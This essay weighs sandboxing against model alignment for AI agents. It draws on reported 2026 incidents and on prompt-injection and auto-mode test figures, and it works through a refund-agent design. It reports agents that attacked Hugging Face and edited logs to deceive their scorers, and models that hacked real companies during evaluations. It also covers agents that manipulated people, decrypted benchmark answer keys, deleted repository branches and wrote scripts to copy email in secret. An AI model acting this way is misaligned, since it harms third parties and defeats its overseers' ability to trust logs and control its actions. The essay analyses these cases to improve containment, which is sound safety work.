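OpenAI had early warnings. Green writes that an internal team saw an agent posting messages in late May and did nothing, and that the company acted only when the agents' traffic crashed the package service in early July. OpenAI then rebuilt the service without fixing a flaw that had been public for weeks. According to Hindustan Times, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on July 19. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the agents also compromised part of the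 company's research infrastructure.

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI and had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and the investigators didn't examine the events of May and early July. The account of the missed warnings therefore rests mostly on OpenAI's own disclosures.

One boundary held. The models' weights, the numbers that make up a neural network, stayed on OpenAI's computers. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that someone could therefore have stopped the agents by switching those computers off. But the agents didn't try to copy themselves elsewhere, so this boundary wasn't tested as the others were.

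In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, the agent had also altered the record, so some of the commands listed were not the ones it had run. The changes were small, and in the cases the investigators saw, they were meant to deceive the scorer, not a person. Still, a company that plans to loosen an agent's sandbox as logs accumulate needs logs that the agent can't alter.

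### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, according to its July 30 account, quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs and three outside organizations. The earliest dated from April, so the company had missed it for about three months.

The evaluation prompt described a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner. Claude could reach real companies without defeating a sandbox, and it got into their systems with basic techniques. One company became a target because it had the same name as a fictional company in the test.

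The damage varied. Hindustan Times reports that Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a business's user data and deleted records, and that an internal research model compromised unrelated accounts before it stopped. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public index, and 15 real systems ran it before automated scanners had it removed about an hour later. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information.

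Anthropic says Claude believed everything it could reach was part of the exercise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz only partly accepts this explanation in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. One model recognized that its target was real and stopped, and he thinks the others should have done the same but probably rationalized the evidence away.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That may understate the risk, because 141,006 is the number of runs Anthropic reviewed, and the passages Willison quotes don't include how many of those had internet access. If only a tenth had it, the rate among those runs was ten times as high.

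OpenAI (2026) describes a similar case, in which one of its models attacked a real website during a test by Irregular, an outside security company. A misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet. Here too, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain.

### Internet access at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately turned on internet access so that agents could download their own tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. It also disabled the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks.

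According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. The prompt didn't explain what the agents could do on the open internet, and AISI considers this omission a possible cause of what followed. AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions. Hindustan Times attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that the models tried to manipulate people to get what they needed.

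AISI intended a boundary, but nothing outside the agents enforced it, so in that sense they were not isolated from the internet at all. Its monitoring did work, however. The evaluation started on July 25, an alert about unusual data transfers exposed the activity on July 28, and AISI contained it within about an hour. AISI caught the problem much sooner than OpenAI or Anthropic had, even though it placed the fewest limits on its agents.

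In one of its two actions, GPT-5.6 Sol put attack code on a server that anyone on the internet could reach. The setup didn't work, and AISI found no evidence that an outside system had contacted it. AISI still counted the action as unsanctioned, partly because it involved real services outside the test. As with a trespass that does no damage, the objection is that owners have the right to decide who uses their services.

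### A leak through a permitted destination

In the Claude Cowork leak, a user's documents went to an attacker's account on Anthropic's servers. People use Cowork every day, and its normal safeguards were on. Anthropic says that "the sandbox worked perfectly" and that the data left anyway.

Anthropic had thought of its egress list as a filter on destinations. It now treats each entry as permission for the agent to do everything it can at that destination. The failure was in a proxy that Anthropic had written itself, and the company concludes that custom-built software is often the weakest layer.

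### What would have prevented each failure

A stronger sandbox would have helped in only one of the four cases:

| Case | Stronger sandbox | Connection test before the run | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Would have helped | Would probably have passed | Repairs, and a response to early warnings |
| Anthropic's evaluations | No help | Would have exposed the mistake | A check that the internet was off |
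| AISI | No help | No help, since access was on by design | An enforced limit on what agents did online |
| Claude Cowork | No help | No help, since the proxy blocked unlisted hosts | A narrower rule for a permitted host |

So a company could buy the best virtual machine available and still repeat three of these failures. But we can't tell from four disclosed cases which kind of failure is most common. A company learns of a misconfiguration only if it looks for one, as Anthropic did, and may not publish what it finds.

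### Neglected security or failed alignment

People who work in security mostly blame the companies' infrastructure. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew such incidents could happen but didn't take basic measures to prevent them. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes that an openly available model from 2025 could have done something similar with the right tools, though he offers no test of this. He thinks people are surprised only because they assume OpenAI's sandboxes are sounder than they are.

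Others put most of the blame on alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches what its developers want. Mowshowitz accepts that infrastructure and supervision failed too, but he thinks the alignment failure matters most. He considers it a failure whenever a model tries to attack a target it should recognize as real, even if the sandbox stops it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and will cheat to get them. He thinks the Hugging Face attack unfolded much as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles or aim for full control. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

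The best evidence for this side is the agents' own reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined because they expected it to help their peers. A better sandbox would have stopped them from joining, but they would still have been willing to.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write AI as Normal Technology, argue that the Hugging Face incident was mainly a security failure, because known methods of control would have prevented it. But they also argue that controlling more capable agents will require new research, not just thirty-year-old security techniques. They expect an extra dollar spent on control to do more good than one spent on alignment. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

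James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, said in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* that both the technology and the people overseeing it worried him. He wants stronger sandboxes, which his research group works on, and he wants society to decide how much speed to give up for safety. He spoke in early August, before the outside investigators had published, and warned that the companies' accounts were plausible but hard to verify.

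Green sides with the security camp on the incident itself. He argues that OpenAI's containment was so poor that we can't tell from the incident whether the models or the infrastructure were the real problem. He is less confident that better containment will be enough. Useful agents need outside information, and he compares a sandbox with an open data connection to a prison with strong walls whose front gate admits visitors and packages all day. The walls force all traffic through the gate, but someone still has to inspect it. There is too much for people to inspect, so the company has to use another model and trust it. Green quotes an engineer on OpenAI's agent security team who says that thousands of researchers keep changing the training environments, and any change can undermine the assumptions behind the security. The engineer has an interest in the job looking hard, but the point counts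 against the claim that good containment would have taken little effort.

The two explanations are compatible, because the harm at Hugging Face required agents willing to attack and a boundary they could defeat. Fixing either problem would have prevented it. The debate over which failure "really" caused the incident is mostly about which one companies can fix sooner and more reliably.

### What this means for the overhead and requirement views

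If neglect was the main cause, the overhead view survives as a standard. Fixing a known flaw and following up a suspicious message would have cost OpenAI very little useful work, so the expected-cost rule would have recommended both. It does worse as a way to run a company. Green concludes that no security team at OpenAI had clear authority over the research teams, whose work is closely tied to how the company plans to make money. The people who found the limits annoying could therefore decide how much limitation to accept, while Hugging Face bore part of the harm. (Narayanan and Kapoor would make companies liable for what their agents do.)

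If alignment was the main cause, the chance of misbehavior was higher than OpenAI had assumed, and the overhead view supports more isolation until training improves. That view also has to account for agents influencing each other. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting to misbehave. If they act independently, the company should expect one misbehaving agent on average. If the first one always draws in others until 700 are involved, the average rises to about 440, because there is a 63% chance that at least one agent starts. These numbers are invented, but recruitment on this scale is not far-fetched, since over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. Keeping agents apart can therefore be worth far more than an estimate for a single agent suggests.

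OpenAI limited what its agents could reach, at least on paper. They were supposed to reach only a package service, but they reached another company's servers. This weakens the apparent advantage of the requirement view, which is that a limit on the damage agents can do applies whatever their motives are.

This is a problem for the idea of a ceiling. *B(s)* depends on how good an agent is at breaking out, though not on how willing it is to misbehave. On a strict reading, a sandbox that might fail has the same blast radius as no sandbox, so hardly any useful deployment could meet a ceiling. Someone who holds the requirement view must instead limit the chance of damage above *b* to at most some small number *ε*, even if the agent tries as hard as it can.

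A company still has no reason to loosen its sandbox when a model behaves better, but it does have reason to strengthen it as models become more skilled. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who concluded from his experiments with GPT-5.6-Cyber that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent with such skills. A company can at least estimate *ε* by having capable agents attack its sandbox under supervision.

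A requirement such as a ceiling also needs someone with the power to enforce it by stopping a run. According to OpenAI's August report, which Green quotes, the company was still writing clearer rules about who could do that.

### From evaluations to ordinary use

OpenAI says the tests by AISI and Irregular used reduced safeguards and "did not reflect ordinary deployment". It has an interest in that conclusion, but it is right that the tests don't show how often such incidents happen in ordinary deployment. The agents were told to hack, and at AISI the classifiers that would normally have stopped them were off. If we used Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 as the breach rate in the earlier expected-cost example, isolation would be worth about 77 times its price, but that rate doesn't measure the risk from an agent that upgrades libraries.

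The evaluations are better evidence of what agents can do. Classifiers block the use of a skill but don't remove it, so an attacker who gets past them may be able to use it. Developers can also repeat the mistakes that people made, such as misconfiguring a sandbox or permitting too broad a destination, whether or not the model's safeguards are on.

Ordinary use can even be more dangerous in one respect, because deployed agents read material from people who want to manipulate them. Green considers this the most pressing problem. OpenAI reported that one agent judged the attack on Hugging Face "clearly unethical" and then changed course when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Green imagines personal agents that follow instructions from email and shared documents and pass them on to other agents. He expects such worms to spread eventually even among agents like Meta's Muse,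 which runs in a container, can't read the user's credentials and has separate components checking its actions. Every agent could stay inside its own sandbox, and perhaps under its own ceiling, while the group did a lot of harm.

So far, the evidence from ordinary products is mostly flaws that researchers reported. Anthropic received several such reports about Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026. In three of them, code ran before the user had agreed to trust a project. In October 2026, Willison described a flaw that let untrusted code escape a sandboxed preview in ChatGPT and read a signed-in user's private data. OpenAI has since fixed it. These reports show that such failures are possible, but not how often they happen.

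The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March, according to Hindustan Times. The increase may reflect more agents in use or more people reporting incidents after the news from OpenAI, so it doesn't show that a typical agent had become more dangerous.

On November 18, OpenAI disclosed another incident, in which an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but never ran them. The agent wrote the scripts after a reset of its context, the working memory that holds its instructions and results so far. OpenAI suspects that training meant to help models resist prompt injection caused the behavior. If so, a model-level safeguard created the danger. A limit on who could receive the email would have contained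 it even if the agent had run the scripts.

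## Can better-behaved models replace isolation?

Companies isolate agents because the agents might do harm. If isolation only makes up for unreliable models, people should need less of it as models improve, and eventually none. Philosophers were discussing a version of this idea more than a decade ago.

### What an AI can do and what it wants

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes two general ways to control an AI system far more intelligent than people, as John Danaher explains on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014). Capability control limits what the AI can do, so that it can't threaten people whatever its motives are. Motivation selection gives it motives that make it benevolent, or at least harmless. A sandbox is a form of capability control, and training a model to care about its user's interests is a form of motivation selection.

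*Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's guide to the book, lists several methods of capability control. "Boxing", the closest to a sandbox, minimizes contact between the AI and the outside world. "Stunting" limits the AI's abilities or information. "Tripwires" are tests the AI doesn't know about, and its operators shut it down if it fails one.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "Oracle AI", which is confined so strictly that it acts on the world only by answering questions. They consider it safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous, because a clever enough oracle could use its answers to manipulate whoever reads them.

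One argument holds that confinement can only be temporary. A box that lets nothing out is useless, so every useful box has an opening, and a more capable AI can do more through the same opening. People could keep narrowing it, but then someone less careful would build an AI without a box and get more work out of it. *Superintelligence 13* therefore compares capability control to slowing down AI research, since both help only while people look for a better solution. According to *Superintelligence 20*, Bostrom concludes that people will eventually have to choose the AI's motives. *Superintelligence 13* adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a confined AI might be almost as useful as an unconfined one with good motives.

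On this argument, confinement is temporary because a sufficiently capable AI will get around it. That doesn't make confinement unnecessary or justify loosening a sandbox that still works. Loosening one requires evidence that the model inside has become safe enough.

Bostrom was also mainly concerned with the AI's own motives. Today's agents face outside attackers as well, and an agent with excellent motives can still be fooled.

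### How often attacks succeed

Resistance to prompt injection is the best-measured part of an agent's behavior. The attack success rates given earlier for Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100, come from tests designed by the security firm Gray Swan. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 9.5% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰).

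Rounding alone could explain this gap, since a single-attempt rate of 0.057% rounds to 0.1% and would give about 5.5% after 100 independent attempts. But an older model shows the same pattern, with a gap too large for rounding to explain. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two rates would have been about 38% and 99%.

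This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that 7% of the test scenarios are vulnerable, that one attack in 70 works on those, and that none works on the rest. A single attempt then succeeds 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeds in only 5.3% of scenarios, because no attack works on most of them. The attackers in the tests also adapted to the model's responses, which should have raised the success rate, so the differences between scenarios must have had a larger effect.

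An attacker who finds a scenario in which a model is vulnerable can reuse it against every agent that runs that model.

Newer models do better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, released in July. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. (Opus 4.8 did worse on a single attempt than the older Opus 4.7, probably because the benchmarks differ, so these figures don't form one series.)

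The improvement isn't universal. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts, almost the same as the 20.8% for GPT-5.5. The best non-Anthropic model was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%. A company that loosened its sandbox because of Opus 5's results would have to tighten it again before switching to one of these models.

The setting matters as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same kind of attack reached it through a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. VentureBeat also reports that an adaptive attack tool succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. A stronger attack may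 account for the difference, so these results don't show that Opus 4.8 is the weaker model. Still, a 0% success rate in one coding test is weak evidence that a model will resist a different attacker.

The most encouraging result comes from browsers, where earlier models were particularly weak. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios that used Anthropic's own software. Even if those scenarios are typical of what the agent will meet, it could still be vulnerable in up to 2.3% of the scenarios it meets, at 95% confidence. And they may not be typical, since attackers will look for scenarios that Anthropic left out. *Agentic AI Security* cites research in which adaptive attacks got past eight published defenses with a 50% success rate. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully solve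 prompt injection.

### Actions nobody asked for

An agent can also do harm without an attacker. Anthropic calls an action "overeager" when the model takes initiative in a way the user didn't intend. In incidents from the company's internal log, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, and another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster.

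Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model checks risky actions, misses about 17% of overeager actions and blocks about 0.4% of harmless ones. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarized the evaluation, the 0.4% comes from 10,000 real actions, but the 17% comes from only 52 overeager ones, of which about nine got through. With so few examples, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In a separate test of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, auto mode missed 5.7%.

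The evaluation also shows that Anthropic let more overeager actions through to keep interruptions rare. Auto mode's quick first check missed only 6.6% of overeager actions, but it would have stopped 8.5% of harmless ones. A second check clears nearly all of those false alarms, but it also clears some overeager actions that the first check caught. So a model-level safeguard also has overhead, and its designers choose how much harm to accept in return for fewer interruptions.

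Auto mode did much worse in a test that used deliberately ambiguous requests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes tasks that place permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so that a vague request could apply to either. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorized actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorized ones. These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because ordinary work is rarely so ambiguous. But the 17% may be too low for people who often write vague requests such as "clean up the old branches".

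A better model can still be a good replacement for a person who approves commands. Anthropic found that auto mode blocked actions at the same rate however long a session lasted, while people suffer from approval fatigue. The company also reports fewer harmful actions with auto mode than with manual approval. But Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace a sandbox.

Auto mode misses 17% of harmful actions. If a sandbox contained 90% of those, 1.7% of harmful actions would get past both. To remove the sandbox without letting more harm through, Anthropic would have to reduce auto mode's misses from 17% to 1.7%. The 90% is invented, but the model would have to improve a lot to replace any effective sandbox.

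### An obedient agent and a deceived user

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, an employee pasted an attacker's prompt into Claude Code, which sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The case matters here because the model was following its user's instructions.

An engineer who really does want to copy her credentials to a new server could type exactly the same words. Claude would receive the same text in both cases, so it would have no basis for helping one user and refusing the other. The cases differ in who wrote the prompt, but Claude never sees the email that shows this. Anthropic explains that its model-level safeguards rely on what the user intends, but they have to infer that from the same text.

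Anthropic adds that a human contractor would have done the same, though a cautious one would probably have asked why a routine setup had to send a secret key outside the company. A later model might ask too. But the employee trusted the colleague who had sent the prompt, and might well have told Claude to go ahead.

Developers could instead train the model never to send credentials to an unfamiliar address, whoever asks. This might well have stopped the attack, but it would also stop the engineer with a legitimate reason. An egress rule has the same drawback but is more reliable, so the training would be a weaker imitation of isolation rather than a replacement for it.

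After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's chat system, to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. An agent could now come across the prompt there without any user pasting it. The staff added a distinctive marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### Rarer failures and larger damage

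The two trends that Anthropic reports, rarer failures and larger possible damage, pull in opposite directions. Expected harm is the product of the two, so it can go either way. Here is an invented example:

| Agent | Chance of failure per task | Damage | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | $5 |
| New model, same access | 1 in 100,000 | $50,000 | $0.50 |
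| New model, more repositories | 1 in 100,000 | $200,000 | $2 |
| New model, live database | 1 in 100,000 | $2 million | $20 |

The new model fails a tenth as often in every row, but expected harm still rises in the last row because each failure does forty times as much damage. Expected harm also grows with the number of tasks. If the company gives the new model access to more repositories and then runs ten times as many tasks, expected harm per year is four times what it was with the old model.

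Only part of the second trend is outside people's control. Models become more skilled whether or not a particular company wants them to, but people decide how much access to grant, and they grant more partly because the model has been behaving well. Suppose the company in the example keeps expanding the new model's access until expected harm is back at $5 a task. It would then be accepting damage of up to $500,000 from a single failure, ten times as much as before, because failures are ten times rarer.

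The extra access has offset the company's whole improvement in safety. Someone who holds the overhead view can accept that, provided the company can survive a $500,000 loss and the access is useful, but someone who holds the requirement view can't, because the blast radius is ten times what it was.

As models make fewer blunders, a larger share of their remaining failures may be skilled ones, which do more damage and are harder for a sandbox to contain. Anthropic has seen Claude search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It has also seen Claude work out which benchmark it was taking and decrypt the answer key, which a weaker model couldn't have done.

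### The case for loosening limits gradually

The strongest case for loosening isolation is that restrictions should ease as test results improve, even if models aren't yet safe. A company that chose its network rules for a model like Opus 4.5, against which 4.7% of single strong attacks succeeded, chose them for a risk that has since fallen. If it keeps every rule whatever the tests show, it is no longer treating isolation as a means of preventing harm. It also gives up more useful work, because a better agent could do more with the access the rules block.

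Companies already extend trust gradually to people. A new employee may start by reading the live database and get permission to change it six months later. Each step is small and easy to reverse, and it provides evidence about whether to take the next one. Planning to relax an AI agent's isolation may even be safer than never relaxing it, since developers tend to switch off a sandbox they find unbearable.

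The requirement view leaves less room for better behavior to replace isolation, because the limit it sets doesn't depend on how well the model behaves. But other improvements can justify more access. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, but it expects companies to release equally capable models more widely as defenders strengthen critical systems. When the systems an agent might attack become harder to damage, the agent can do less harm with the same access, so people with either view can accept giving it more.

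### Evidence for each step

Different kinds of access call for different evidence:

- Before an agent may freely change a project that has backups, the company should show that it can restore them. This hardly depends on the model.
- Before an agent with private data may contact more hosts, testers should attack it in the setting where it will work, as many times as a real attacker could. They should also repeat the phishing exercise, since a model can pass every other test and still obey a deceived user.
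- Before an agent may change live systems, the company needs to know how often it does serious damage. Anthropic grades harm from 0 to 10, where 0 is a reversible change to a local file, 7 is deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is something like leaking all of a company's source code. A low average would not be enough, because a thousand zeros can hide one ten.

In the earlier example with three network settings, opening the network further requires much stronger evidence that the model will behave well. Moving from a closed network to a short list of hosts saved $6,000 a year and added $900,000 to the blast radius, so it pays off if the yearly chance of misbehavior is below 1 in 150. Moving from the short list to an open network saved another $3,000 a year but added $9 million, so the chance has to be below 1 in 3,000.

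To be 95% confident of the first figure, the company would need about 450 years of agent work without an attempt at misbehavior, and for the second, about 9,000 years. With 100 agents, that would take four and a half years for the first figure and 90 for the second. A vendor monitoring 100,000 similar agents could collect 9,000 years of experience in about five weeks, so vendors may be the only ones who can justify the later steps. But vendors also profit when customers grant more access, which is a good reason to have outsiders check the numbers.

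Even that much data describes only one version of one model, and companies replace their models every few months. Relying on it also assumes that the agent will behave the same way after the limits are gone. *Superintelligence 13* records Bostrom's view that observing an AI's behavior isn't a reliable way to control it, because an AI with bad motives could behave well until it had more power. Nobody has shown that current agents do this on purpose. But a model that can identify its benchmark can sometimes tell that it is being tested, so its good behavior there is weaker evidence.

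Attackers will change their behavior once an agent is no longer isolated. Few people attack an agent that can't reach anything valuable, so a year without a successful attack on a closed network is weak evidence that the agent will be safe in its first month on an open one.

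## How does the answer change the design of a deployment?

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to read its customers' emails, look up their orders and issue refunds. The shop gets 400 emails a day, and 70 of them lead to a refund. Sixty of those refunds are for $50 or less and average $20, while the other ten average $120. The key to the shop's payment service can refund any order from the past 60 days, and those orders are worth $1.8 million altogether. Each refund that an employee has to handle instead of the agent costs the shop $4. (All of these figures are invented.)

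Two designers who agree on every number could still build different systems if one sees isolation as overhead and the other sees it as a requirement.

### Starting with broad access

The designer who treats isolation as overhead starts by giving the agent the same access as a support employee: the whole mailbox, the order database, the payment key and an open internet connection. For two weeks, employees check each refund before it goes out, and she records which permissions the agent uses. The agent never edits an order or exports the database, and it visits only two couriers' tracking pages. She removes the unused permissions and blocks all other websites, since neither restriction seems to reduce the work the agent can do.

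A limit on refunds reduces the work the agent can do, so she compares three settings. The last column shows the most the agent could wrongly pay out between 6 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, when nobody is watching.

| Limit per refund and per 24 hours | Refunds sent to staff | Yearly cost | Largest weekend loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $0 | $1.8 million |
| $500 and $10,000 | 1 a week | $208 | $30,000 |
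| $50 and $2,000 | 10 a day | $14,600 | $6,000 |

If every failure did the maximum damage, the $500 setting would pay for itself as long as the yearly chance of a failure was above about 1 in 8,500. Tightening it to $50 would cost about $14,400 a year and save at most another $24,000 if a failure happened, so the yearly chance would have to be above 60% to justify it. Most failures would do less damage than that, which makes the $50 setting even less worthwhile, so she chooses $500.

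She also lets support staff grant exceptions. If a courier loses a truckload of parcels, a supervisor can lift the daily limit in a minute and the agent can refund everyone that afternoon. But a supervisor who lifts it on Friday and forgets to restore it raises the largest possible weekend loss back to $1.8 million. She has good reason to make exceptions expire after four hours, since that would prevent this and take almost no extra work.

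### Starting with no access

The designer who holds the requirement view starts with the loss. The shop's owners tell him that they could absorb $6,000 over a weekend, and that no customer's details may go to anyone else. He gives the agent no access at all, then adds what each step of the task needs:

1. A program outside the sandbox hands the agent one email. The sandbox can contact the language model but no other outside service.
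2. The agent asks for the sender's orders. A lookup service returns only the orders placed from that email address, with their delivery status, so the agent doesn't need the couriers' websites.
3. The agent proposes a refund. A separate refund service holds the payment key and checks the order, the amount and the day's total before it pays.
4. The mail program sends the agent's reply to the address on the order, so an impostor who forges a customer's address gets nothing back.

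After each email, the system deletes the sandbox.

Even the connection to the model needs care, because data leaked out of Claude Cowork through a permitted destination. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token, and the shop could do something similar.

The refund limits are easy to get wrong. The $50 limit has to apply to each order, because if it applied to each payment, the agent could refund $200 on one order in four payments. The $2,000 limit should cover the past 24 hours. If it reset at midnight, the agent could refund $2,000 on Friday evening, on Saturday, on Sunday and early on Monday, for a loss of $8,000 instead of $6,000. The service also has to reserve the money for one refund before it checks the next. Otherwise, if two $50 refunds arrived together when the total was $1,950, it could approve both and exceed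 the limit.

The daily total keeps the weekend loss to $6,000. The $50 limit makes single mistakes small. It also prevents ordinary refunds, which would otherwise come to $2,400 a day, from using up the daily total before the day ends.

He also has to decide what happens when a limit stops working. If the refund service can't read its running total, it issues no refunds. If the sandbox doesn't start, the emails wait for staff, so a two-hour failure would delay about 33 of them. The other designer may well decide that running the agent without a sandbox for two hours carries a smaller expected loss than 33 late replies.

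GitLab's coding agent offers customers this choice. By default, if the sandbox can't start, the agent's job runs without it and a warning appears in the log. Administrators can turn on a setting that makes the job fail instead, and individual projects can't override it. But GitLab concedes that the setting can't guarantee isolation in projects that supply their own container image, because the check only looks for the sandbox program, and those projects control which program it finds.

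### Comparing the two refund agents

| | Overhead view | Requirement view |
|---|---|---|
| Largest refund loss in a weekend | $30,000, or $1.8 million if someone lifts the limits | $6,000 |
| Refunds interrupted | About 1 a week | 10 a day, and more on busy days |
| Who may relax a limit | Support staff | The finance director |
| Main tests before release | How often the agent makes a wrong refund or obeys a planted instruction | Whether the limits hold when the agent tries to exceed them |
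| Main records | Permissions used, exceptions granted, refunds that turned out to be wrong | Requests, refusals, running totals, changes to limits |

The stricter design works worst on unusual days. If the shop sends 300 people the wrong item and each claims $20, the agent can pay at most 100 before it reaches the $2,000 limit. Staff must handle the rest or call the finance director. An attacker could also use up the limit deliberately, leaving honest customers waiting. If this happens often, the support team will probably ask for a way around the refund service, and the finance director may be tempted to give them one.

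To test the stricter design, someone spends an afternoon acting as a hostile agent. They request a $51 refund, ask for another customer's order, submit two refunds at once and switch off the refund service halfway through a task. But the design could pass every test and the agent could still refund the wrong customers $40 at a time, so the shop also has to check the agent's judgment before using it. Testing the looser design takes longer because the designer needs enough past emails and planted attacks to estimate a failure rate, and she has to repeat the tests when the model changes.

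A designer who sees isolation as a cost needs records that show which limits hinder work and which permissions nobody uses, so that she can adjust them. A designer who sees isolation as a goal needs records that prove the limits held. Neither can rely on a log that the agent can edit, and some of OpenAI's agents did edit logs during the Hugging Face attack.

The $6,000 figure also depends on the refund service, which the shop wrote itself, having no serious flaw. If the payment company offers its own daily limit, setting that to $2,000 as well would keep the loss within the ceiling even if the shop's service failed.

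### What the end-in-itself view would add

Someone who sees isolation as a goal in itself would have little to add about refunds, because the money belongs to the shop and the shop has agreed to let the agent spend it.

The order database is different, because customers may have a claim over who reads their records. On the strongest version of the view, limiting the agent's lookups would have value even if the agent would certainly never misuse another customer's order. The designer would keep the limit after years without an incident, even if removing it made the agent faster. She might also tell customers that an agent reads their mail and let them choose a person instead. That choice protects their control over who reads their information more directly than a sandbox does, though it isn't a form of isolation.

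### Three designs at Anthropic

Products mix the two approaches, and a single company may make different choices for different users. On claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, not on the user's computer, and the files last only for that session. Anthropic describes the blast radius (how much damage a failure could do) as minimal, but says this setup also limits Claude, because it can't open the user's files or keep a workspace between sessions. The container mainly protects Anthropic's systems, and its customers from each other.

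Claude Code needs the developer's files and tools, so it runs on the developer's computer. A process outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside it, and the user can approve an exception, much as support staff at the shop can lift a limit. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, but Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click can still get a command to run outside it.

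Anthropic accepts this partly because most users are developers, who can read the commands. In its usage data, experienced users approve commands automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble. Anthropic warns that watching gets harder as agents write more ambitious commands, and harder still when several agents run at once.

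Claude Cowork is for office workers, who may not know that `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;` deletes every file whose name ends in ".tmp". Anthropic therefore wanted a boundary that was always on. In the original version, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, including its control loop, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. No process outside the virtual machine could grant an exception. Users could still choose how much of their own work to put at risk by sharing a folder as read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete.

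In that version, the agent couldn't run at all if the virtual machine didn't start, so it couldn't tell the user what was wrong. Anthropic then moved the control loop outside the virtual machine and left code execution inside. It says the change had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still limits the files and hosts that the agent's code can reach. That seems right for the code, but the loop now runs directly on the user's computer and handles text from files that strangers may have written, so a bug in the loop could do more harm than before.

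The shop could copy this arrangement. A control loop outside the sandbox could notify a customer that a reply will be late, while the refund service still issues no refunds until the sandbox is working.

Anthropic also moved local connectors out of the virtual machine. These are small programs that link Claude to other software, such as a database on the same computer. Connectors were harder to audit inside the virtual machine and tended to break when it updated, and some had to run outside it anyway. Administrators now decide which ones to allow, as they would with any other software. Moving the connectors gives up more isolation than moving the loop, because the virtual machine no longer limits what a connector does.

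### Codex on Windows

OpenAI's Codex had no sandbox on Windows when David Wiesen joined the team in September 2025. Users had to approve nearly every command or let the agent run without restrictions. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains which of Windows' own tools OpenAI rejected:

- AppContainer gives strong isolation to apps that know in advance what they need, but a coding agent may need any program a developer uses.
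- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine. Codex has to work on the developer's actual files and tools, and the home edition of Windows doesn't include it.
- Integrity labels can stop a low-trust program from changing most files. But labeling the project folder so that Codex could write to it would let every other low-trust program write there too.

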